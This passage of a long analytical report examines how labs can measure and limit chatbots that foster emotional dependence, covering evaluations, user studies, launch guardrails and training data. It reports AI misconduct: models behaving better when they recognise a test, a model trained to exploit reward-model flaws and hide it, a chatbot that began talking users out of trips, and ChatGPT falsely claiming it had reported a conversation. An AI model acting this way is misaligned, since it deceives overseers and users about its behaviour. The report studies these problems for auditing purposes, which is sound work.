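| INTIMA | Whether replies to emotional messages encourage companionship | Whether the chatbot lets the user leave, and whether the bond does harm |
| HumaneBench | Respect for well-being, including under hostile instructions | Memory and notifications in the finished app |
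| Farewell audit | How real apps reply to a goodbye | Long relationships and users who leave silently |
| OpenAI's emotional-reliance test | Breaches of OpenAI's policy in long simulated chats | Clingy behaviour that the policy allows |

INTIMA comes closest to measuring encouragement of attachment, while OpenAI's test is about unhealthy dependence. A lab's model could therefore do well on OpenAI's test and badly on INTIMA, and both results could be correct. Neither test would necessarily penalize a curiosity hook such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing", so a tester who cares about these hooks will have to add tests for them.

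### How a good score can mislead

Single-prompt tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they can't show a pattern that develops over a conversation. If a chatbot asks another question after every answer, each reply looks attentive on its own, and the problem appears only when the user has repeatedly tried to stop.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI looked for signs of such recognition in the written reasoning its models produce before acting. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 8.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the real work on which OpenAI based the tasks. These rates may not apply to emotional conversations, but a scripted lonely user with a tidy life story may be just as easy to recognize. A tester can remove the conversations that show such signs and see whether the result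 changes. When OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Sol, a related model, its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on serious misbehaviour hardly changed. The check misses cases where the model recognizes a test without writing that down.

Using real conversations would make the test more realistic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and compared the rates of bad answers. A lab could do the same with conversations in which the user said goodbye. The method replaces only one answer in each conversation, so the lab would still need simulated users to test for patterns that develop over several answers.

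Testing the model alone can make a product look better or worse than it is. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the additional safeguards that protect ChatGPT's users, which can make the product look less safe. But testing the model alone can also miss the effects of memory and notifications. Both mattered to the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed, some of whom felt closer to a companion because it remembered details about them.

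Unprompted messages will become more common as chatbots turn into agents that work on their own. In late September OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that follow up with users by text message, email and Slack. The appendix on dots in the GPT-6 Astra card reports new tests of security, deception and obedience to restrictions, but none of emotional reliance. Dots are meant for work, and GPT-6 Astra's own score on emotional reliance gives some indication of how they will talk, but it can't show how often they will contact someone who has stopped replying.

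An automated grader may have the same flaw as the chatbot it tests. If both learned from people who like reassurance, the grader may pass a clingy reply as kind. In mental-health conversations, OpenAI's automated grader recorded about 90% fewer failures in the October version of GPT-5 than in the August version. OpenAI reported that experts found only 39% fewer undesired answers in the October version than in the older GPT-4o. The different baselines could explain the gap, but so could a lenient grader. To find out, the lab should have experts and the grader mark the same answers. Testers can also include replies known to be clingy and count how many the grader catches.

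Scores also become less informative once engineers work to improve them. OpenAI credits its simulated conversations with helping it make its models safer, which is a good use of a test. But a model can learn to avoid the familiar failures and still fail in other ways, as the booking chatbot did when it stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips. The lab should keep some test scripts from the people who train the model.

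### The chance of finding a hidden trait

All these tests look for behaviours that someone has already thought of. Blind auditing exercises check whether auditors can find a trait that nobody has described to them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed.

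Later exercises have used AI agents as auditors and planted other traits, including a tendency to build emotional bonds with users. The agents found some of the traits and missed others, and their success depended on their tools and on how the researchers had trained the trait into the model. These results suggest that conversation alone is a poor way to search for a trait the auditor can't specify in advance, but they don't show how likely auditors are in general to detect a model that tries to hold on to users.

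An auditor testing for attachment has an advantage over the teams in a blind exercise, who had to consider every possible fault. The auditor can test for the suspected fault directly by saying goodbye to the chatbot many times. But researchers plant traits strong enough to be worth finding, while a lab that selects for attachment without intending to may produce a slight tendency spread over many answers, or one that appears only with certain users.

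The choice of scripted users matters most in that last case. If a behaviour appears in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a chatbot tries to hold on to the user in 1% of its conversations with dependent users and never with anyone else. If 2% of the scripted users are dependent, p is 0.0002, and the chance of seeing the behaviour in 1,000 conversations is only 18%. If all of them are dependent, 1,000 conversations will almost certainly reveal it.

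A lab can measure how well its auditors detect attempts to hold on to users. It can train some copies of its model to try to keep users from leaving, some strongly and others weakly, mix them with ordinary copies, and count how many the auditors identify. If the auditors miss the copies with a weak tendency, then finding nothing in the real model doesn't rule out a weak tendency there.

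## Measuring dependence among users

Saying goodbye to a chatbot a thousand times shows how it treats people who want to leave. It can't show whether real users find it hard to leave, or whether they see less of their friends than they used to. Researchers have four main ways of finding out:

| Method | What it records | What else could explain a worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | How people say they feel and behave | A bad week, or an unusual set of people who chose to answer |
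| Usage logs | How often and how long people use the chatbot | A job that requires it |
| Classifiers (programs that label conversations) | Emotional language in chats | Role-play, or an affectionate way of writing |
| Withdrawal experiments | How people's lives change when they stop | Losing a useful tool, or guessing what the researchers expect |

Each method can also miss dependence. The student who runs every text message past the chatbot writes nothing affectionate to it, so a classifier would probably miss her. A questionnaire relies on people noticing a problem, but Claude users gave high ratings to conversations in which they had come to believe something false.

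The result can depend heavily on the method. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,131 American users of Character.AI why they used it. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason. But 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with their favourite chatbot, and 93% of the 237 people who shared their chat histories had at least one conversation that looked like companionship.

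### Whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek chatbots

In the same study, which later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The gap was about as large as the one between single users and users with partners. It was wider among people who were more willing to confide in the chatbot.

Stanford summarized this work in August under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't measure whether loneliness worsened. Someone whose wife has just died may confide in a chatbot because they are already unhappy and have few people to talk to. In the chats where users disclosed most, 18% of the content was about suicidal thoughts, and many of these users were probably in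 distress before they opened the app. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause. The link with confiding was also not statistically significant when they identified companionship users by how users described the relationship instead of by their stated main reason for using the chatbot.

However, they also found that people who used Character.AI more intensely reported higher well-being overall. Their measure of intensity included questions about how emotionally connected users felt to their chatbots.

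Following the same people over time gives better evidence. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people's social use of chatbots rose, they tended to report more loneliness later, on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected.

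Both effects may be real, in which case they would reinforce each other. But Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Knowing which change came first also doesn't rule out a common cause. Moving to a new city could lead someone to start chatting with a bot in March and leave them feeling isolated by June.

### OpenAI's studies with MIT

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before late 2024. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that OpenAI then ran with the MIT Media Lab.

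Researchers ran classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names, without any person reading the chats. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting some real attachment.

The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode very heavily. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered some of them in over half their conversations. Over time, emotional language held steady or declined for most people and increased for a small minority. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in the users' lives had caused those increases.

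The second study was a trial in which researchers paid 2,539 people $100 each to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a voice with an engaging personality or a voice with a neutral one, and to discuss set personal topics, set practical topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups.

By the end, the 981 people who finished were slightly less lonely on average but socialized less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused these changes, but comparisons between groups are more informative. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice reported less loneliness and less emotional dependence than people who used text. People who discussed personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

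However, comparing people at the same amount of use can hide harm. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them dependent, the comparison removes that effect. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, more came from the group with an engaging voice and free choice of topic than from any other group. An auditor should ask a lab for the unadjusted difference between groups as well as the difference adjusted for use.

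The heaviest users had the worst results, becoming more dependent and socializing less. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the five minutes, so the researchers can't separate the effects of heavy use from the reasons people use a chatbot heavily. They also first measured dependence at the end of the first week, when some could already have developed, and 61% of the people they recruited did not finish the study.

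### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers that made the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with the user, for example by claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Users can't easily talk a model out of this kind of change, though they might talk it out of following a written instruction.

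They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Research on addiction distinguishes liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to seek it out again). The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep playing slot machines long after they have stopped being fun.

On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Participants with relationship-seeking versions felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. A moderately warm version had the strongest effects. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in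 2025 was a little cooler than that.

These results matter for preference training because raters who use a warm chatbot once will overestimate how much they would enjoy it after a month.

The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot, and people can feel sad about losing something without being dependent on it. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants the option to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Overall, 44% did, but the rate did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking versions and the cold ones.

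The researchers found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they interpret as a sign of dependence forming. That figure alone is weak evidence, because about a quarter of people would have shown the same pattern if both ratings had drifted up or down at random. The difference between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

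Over the four weeks, relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on participants' emotional health, loneliness or social connections. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The trial was short and recruited ordinary adults, so it can't rule out benefits or harms for people who are already isolated or who talk to a chatbot for three hours a night.

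### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, paying them at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people face to face, and they were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

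About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company, and some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. A chatbot can therefore displace contact with other people even when the user feels no bond with it, and a lab that searches only for affectionate conversations will miss this. A lab might also miss it when checking usage logs, because the benefit of stopping was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it.

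The result needs to be replicated. The effect was a third of the size the experiment was designed to detect. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% in the two-week group, and all participants knew which group they were in. The experiment also accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent. Even so, 19% of those who completed the study in the two-week group broke the rules at least once, risking an $80 bonus. Some may have struggled to stop, while others may have had a deadline to meet.

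Users' reactions when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot can indicate how much they depend on it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research by De Freitas and his colleagues on two such changes. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with the less flattering GPT-5. The researchers classified 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

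The forum posts are good evidence that some users were attached, but not that they were dependent, since the widower would grieve for his chatbot too. The posts also can't show how many users felt this way, because people who post on a forum about a chatbot tend to be its keenest users, and one upset person may post many times.

Reddit is also the source for a study of teenagers, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). The study began with 895,600 posts from 260 forums and ended with quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model classified as likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17. Teenagers wrote that AI companions comforted them and let them rehearse difficult conversations. They also described becoming dependent, replacing friends with a chatbot and falling behind at school. Some felt guilt or grief over a companion even though they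 knew it was artificial.

When the researchers checked 1,000 posts, the model's "teenager" labels were right about 95% of the time, but it missed a quarter of the teenagers' posts. A bigger limitation is that their search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with attempts to recover. A lab can therefore use the collection to learn what dependence is like for a teenager, but not to estimate how common it is.

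### How many users show signs of dependence

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the only public estimate of emotional attachment from a major lab's own records. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer figure.

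Surveys produce much higher numbers because they count everyone who uses a chatbot for personal reasons. In a 2026 poll that Boles cites, 27% of Americans did so. Among the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. OpenAI's 0.15% covers something narrower that is closer to dependence, even though it is labeled "attachment".

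The true share could be higher or lower. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose 0.10% of users are truly affected, and the classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would report 0.15%, and nearly half the people it flagged would be false alarms. But it would also miss users like the student. A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people appear every week, fewer people are affected, but for longer, than if new people keep replacing them.

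### Whether attachment is harmful

Some researchers doubt that there is a disorder to measure. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that studies had shown neither true attachment to chatbots nor a distinct addiction to them. The trials are consistent with the doubt about addiction. People with a severe addiction keep seeking something out even as it ruins their health or livelihood, whereas Kirk and colleagues write that their results look more like displacement, in which chatbot use takes time from healthier activities. Whether these bonds meet psychologists' strict definition of attachment matters less to an auditor, because people can grieve over a chatbot, or spend more time with it than they want to, either way.

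Other evidence suggests that companions help. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely each time after using the companion. These results and Folk and Dunn's can both be true, because someone can feel better every evening and still be more isolated at the end of the year. But a lab that removed the companion would immediately take away a real comfort to prevent a harm that researchers have not yet firmly established.

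Users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o argued that adults may choose such bonds for themselves. De Freitas partly agrees. He told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and that the sense of support can make people more resilient, but he worries that whatever the company does next can hurt attached users.

The argument from choice is convincing for the widower, who is content with his habit, but not for the student, who has chosen to stop and can't. Other people have few alternatives. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, several of whom could not afford therapy. The participants valued the help, and some kept using the chatbot even though they worried about becoming dependent on it. "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through," one said. Removing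 the chatbot would leave this person worse off, but their continued use is poor evidence that they want it made better at retaining them.

### How many users a study needs

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot raises the share of users with signs of dependence from 0.15% to 0.20%. Across 800 million weekly users, that would be another 400,000 people. The usual formula for the number of users needed in each group is

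n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of affected users under the old and new versions. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ = 0.0015 and p₂ = 0.0020, n is about 110,000. In groups of that size, the lab would expect 165 affected users with the old version and 220 with the new one.

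In a test with 10,000 users in each group, a lab would expect to find 15 affected users in one group and 20 in the other. The test would detect that rise only about 13% of the time, so the lab could run it, find no significant difference and launch the more harmful version in good faith. The classifier's mistakes make the rise even harder to detect. If it catches 80% of affected users and wrongly flags 0.07% of the others, the lab needs about 206,000 users in each group.

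Outsiders can't recruit that many people or decide which version of ChatGPT each person gets. They would need fewer people if they measured averages. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in a loneliness score takes about 1,600 people in each group, but an average may hardly change when a small minority is badly affected. Outsiders could also recruit only people at high risk. If 5% of a group of isolated users were already dependent, detecting the same proportional rise, to 6.7%, would take about 3,100 people in each group. A university could run that study if the company let it assign the versions.

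Phang and colleagues believe users should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being and agree to take part. That is a good rule for a trial that gives people a chatbot with an engaging voice to find out whether it harms them. But a lab that is already A/B testing a new version could run a dependence classifier on both groups without changing which version anyone gets, though it would still have to protect the privacy of users' conversations.

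## Choosing internal metrics and launch rules that do not reward attachment

A lab that measures dependence during an A/B test should decide before the test begins which results count in a version's favour and which can stop its launch. Otherwise, it could measure dependence and still launch the version with more dependent users because more people came back to it.

### What to count as success

If a lab measures success by return visits, the student and the accountant count equally. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, argues that no lab should optimize for return visits or time spent, because that would reward clinginess. A lab that follows this advice needs a different metric.

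The obvious metric is the number of tasks users complete. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares about whether people leave "having done what you came for". This metric doesn't reward long sessions, and it suits the accountant. It works badly for the widower, who has no task to complete, and the lab often can't see whether anyone sent the letter or cooked the recipe. A chatbot can also inflate the count by suggesting extra tasks. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude often praised a request, answered it and then offered something more, such as other ways to cook potatoes. If each accepted offer counts as a completed task, the lab is still rewarding longer conversations. It can avoid this by counting only what the user came to do.

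A lab could also ask people a few weeks later whether they were glad of the time they spent, much as Allcott and colleagues suggested for social media. This may hurt the business less than the company fears. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that platforms can raise retention further by asking users which items they want to see, instead of relying only on predicted clicks and comments. But surveys are slow, many people ignore them, and they miss users who don't know that a chatbot misled them. The questions also have to be specific, because changes to a feed seldom have a large effect on broad measures such as well-being or satisfaction. A general question may therefore show no difference between two versions of a chatbot even when one is worse. A lab can also get flattering answers by surveying only people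 who still use the product, or by asking them right after a warm goodbye, so it should choose the sample before the test starts and include those who leave.

The third candidate is use within limits that people set for themselves. The user decides how much is too much, so the widower can say good night every evening without anyone counting it as a problem. But few people may set a limit. Most of Allcott and colleagues' volunteers did, with guidance, but Cunningham and colleagues found that people often make little use of controls over their feeds. A lab could also weaken the metric by suggesting generous limits or treating every dismissed reminder as a change of mind. If someone asks for quiet after 11 p.m. and dismisses the reminder on 20 nights out of 30, the lab should record 20 nights over the limit.

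### Facebook's replacement metric

Facebook replaced its measure of success in January 2018 and gave similar reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. He told product managers to aim for "meaningful social interactions", and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to show the effects of the change. They also found that Facebook had a less public motive, because comments, likes and reshares had been falling.

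Facebook assigned points to interactions. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on how well the people knew each other. Before those multipliers, a post with 200 likes scored 200 points, while a post that annoyed ten people into writing substantial comments scored 300.

Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and tests in August 2018 showed that the change had mostly increased the number of daily users. People also found posts from close contacts more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. The company's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had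 raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Facebook staff wrote in internal memos that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That is true, but it doesn't address its researchers' findings about the feed.

The new metric then made the damage harder to repair. Tests showed that false content fell when Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and the company made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other subjects. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions metric.

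A lab could repeat this mistake by replacing time spent with a count of "meaningful conversations", scored by how much people confide in the chatbot. The harm might also come faster. Facebook's metric did much of its harm through publishers, who had to work out what it rewarded, whereas a lab's training process would automatically adjust the model to score well. Facebook's surveys detected the problem within months, so a lab that adopts a new metric should run similar surveys alongside it and write down in advance what result would make it drop the metric.

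### What may block a launch

A guardrail metric is one that can block a launch if it worsens, regardless of the other metrics. After HH, OpenAI promised to block launches this way but set no thresholds.

Retention itself can serve as a guardrail if the lab looks at whose retention rose. Suppose a lab gives a new version to a million users and compares them with a million who keep the old one. It has already identified the 50,000 people in each group who show the most signs of reliance. After 90 days the new version has kept 5,000 more users:

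| Group | Users | Extra users kept | Rise in retention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliant | 50,000 | 3,000 | 6.0 |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |

Five percent of users account for 60% of the retention gain, and their retention rose almost 30 times as much as everyone else's. The launch would pass a rule based only on the total gain.

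The split doesn't prove harm. A blind woman who has the chatbot read her letters aloud may be among the most reliant users, and a better version would help her more than most. But the lab now knows whom to survey. Until it has the survey results, it can count only the other 2,000 in the version's favour, which removes the reward for the 3,000 without anyone having to prove that they are worse off. The drawback is that real improvements for heavy users are not counted.

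Engineers could hide the pattern by defining the reliant group more broadly. If it covers the top 20% of users instead of the top 5%, and the added people behave like everyone else, the group's rise shrinks from 6 points to 1.7. The lab should therefore fix the cutoff in advance and sort people by what they did before the test. It also has to count people who become reliant during the test, because a version could make thousands more users reliant without changing retention among those who already were.

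A guardrail on dependence should require evidence that a new version does not raise it by more than a set limit, since small tests usually miss a rise. The lab could require a test that rules out a rise of more than 0.05 percentage points. With 10,000 users in each group and a starting share of 0.15%, the margin of error is about 0.11 points, so even a harmless version would pass only by chance. With 110,000 in each group, the margin is about 0.03 points, and a harmless version usually passes. This rule gives a team that wants to launch a reason to run a large enough test.

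Each guardrail a lab adds will also stop some harmless versions. If a lab has 20 guardrails, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of harmless versions will set off at least one, and managers will get used to ignoring the alarms. A few guardrails that managers take seriously would probably protect users better.

### Groups that keep the older version

Even a large test can end too soon to show a change's full effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, reports that experiments typically last between three days and three months. It also reports that a change to a social media feed takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect of a change to a chatbot builds up at the same rate and levels off smoothly, a two-week test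 would show less than a third of it, and a six-month test about 98%.

To detect slow effects, a company can use a holdout, a small random group that stays on the older version for months while everyone else gets the new one. Facebook also ran a test in reverse, turning off most of its feed's quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these people were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

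Such reversals are rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But Sigerson and colleagues found that reversals are more common when a company changes the quality of its content, and flattery seems closer to a content quality problem than to an interface change such as a new button.

A holdout that tracks only activity could miss harm from attachment, though. Facebook could tell that clickbait was a problem because its users became less active. People who depend on a chatbot may keep using it even as they see less and less of their friends. The lab therefore has to ask users both inside and outside the holdout about loneliness, time with other people and failed attempts to cut down on chatbot use, and run its dependence classifier on both groups.

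A holdout can also reveal changes too small for a single launch test to detect. If each of ten launches raises the share of dependent users by 0.02 percentage points, the lab will probably miss each increase, even though together they would raise the share from, say, 0.15% to 0.35%. Comparing users with a group that skipped all ten launches would show the total increase, but not which launches caused it.

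The company has to maintain an old model for this, and the people who keep it miss out on improvements. Fixes for emergencies, such as better answers to someone who is suicidal, should go to everyone. The choice of old version also matters, because if OpenAI had used GG as its baseline, a new model could have flattered people just as much and looked harmless. According to *SQR* (2018), a paper on running online experiments, companies leave most long holdouts running and eventually end them without learning anything, so the lab should start with a specific question and an end date. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an easier first step, in which Microsoft checks during a short test whether users are still adapting to a change and usually recommends a longer test if they are.

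### Data to keep out of training

Launch rules can't help much if training has already taught every candidate model to encourage attachment. The easiest data to exclude from training is any record of whether users kept chatting or came back. A model trained on these records learns to keep people chatting and returning. The lab loses little by excluding them, since it can still use them to look for problems.

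Thumbs-up clicks are harder to give up because they come from real users, who have problems that paid raters might never think of. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A lab could therefore have staff investigate the answers people disliked and leave thumbs-up clicks out of the reward. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback, but it did not explain how.

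Excluded data can also return when engineers pick the conversations users liked most as examples for the model to imitate, because the model is then training on users' clicks again. The lab therefore needs a record of how it chose each training set. It should also keep the dependence classifier it uses in launch decisions out of the reward, or the model may learn to evade it.

Training on conversations with dependent users needs more care. If the lab uses these users' ratings, the chatbot learns to please them, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Leaving the conversations out of training gives the chatbot little practice at handling them. Clinicians could rate the chatbot's answers in place of the users. OpenAI had more than 90 physicians help write scoring guides for long, complex conversations, and a lab could use such guides in training as well as testing.

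### Who may overrule a block

A lab needs a way to overrule a blocked launch, because guardrails will stop some harmless versions and a launch may contain an urgent security fix. The head of the product best understands the effects of a delay, but is also responsible for usage figures. A safety executive has less incentive to approve an exception and may be too cautious, while a board can't review weekly launches. One workable rule would let the safety executive grant written exceptions that expire after 30 days and leave any renewal to the board.

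Teams can avoid such a rule by calling a launch a minor update. OpenAI concluded after HH that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The rule should also cover changes to memory, notifications and the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

Outside experts can object more freely than employees, but this helps only if their objections have some effect. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI introduced a group of researchers to advise it and wrote that it remained responsible for its decisions. The following January, the council unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The advisers argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI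 kept working on the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, although by March it had postponed the launch several times, most recently to focus on other priorities. A company that doesn't want to give its advisers a veto could still let them delay a launch until the board has answered them in writing.

The power to block a launch doesn't change the version people already use. OpenAI's study with MIT gave its safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, that some colleagues thought the study was too small, and that the idea stalled for months. If someone had been required to accept or reject it by a set date, users might have had the reminders sooner, or OpenAI would at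 least have had a record of why it decided against them.

### What staff are paid for

People will look for ways around a launch rule if following it costs them their bonus. The Code Orange memo set a goal of 5% more daily users, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report whether anyone's pay depended on it. If a team's bonus rises with total retention, then in the example above the team earns 60% of that bonus from the most reliant 5% of users. The lab could base the bonus only on the retention gain among the other 95%, or delay part of it until a holdout has run for a year. Staff may dislike the wait, especially when a rival pays sooner, and much that a team doesn't control can happen in a year.

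Paying people for low dependence figures would be riskier, because they could lower the figures by making the classifier less sensitive. Bonuses for the people who run the classifier should not depend on its results or on growth.

### Break reminders, dashboards and time limits

Companies have also added features meant to help people use chatbots less. When OpenAI introduced its break reminders, its published example showed the question "is this a good time for a break?" above two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Someone who presses "This was helpful" may only want to stop, so OpenAI would overestimate satisfaction if it counted those clicks as praise. The announcement gave no results, and neither did OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which reported "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls but gave no figures.

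Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, goes further and wants companies to spell out what they don't want their chatbots to do, measure how often it happens, and act on the result. He studied the conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner who spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in 2025 and came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

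Adler also suggests nudging people to end very long chats and start fresh ones, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Users would lose some context they want to keep, and the nudge would help less if the chatbot's memory carried the same delusion into the new chat. ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, so Adler also recommends testing whether chatbots are honest about their abilities. When Brooks then wrote to the company, its support staff explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Adler wants support teams to be able to recognize such cases, though he acknowledges this would be very expensive. A lab that paid for it could also use serious complaints as a guardrail, because they may reveal harms it has no classifier for.

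Anthropic's approach leaves more to the user. In July, Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced a dashboard that summarizes what people use Claude for and when, over periods of up to a year. It also includes questions, such as what they would like to keep doing themselves. People can set quiet hours or a break reminder, and can dismiss either. The first release did not show total time spent. Anthropic promised to add that, but published no measurements of the dashboard's effect with the launch. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude creates the summary only if the user has memory switched on and opens the right settings page, so the student would have to look for it. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) noted that Claude is helping people decide when not to use Claude. A tester should check that advice for clinginess like any other answer.

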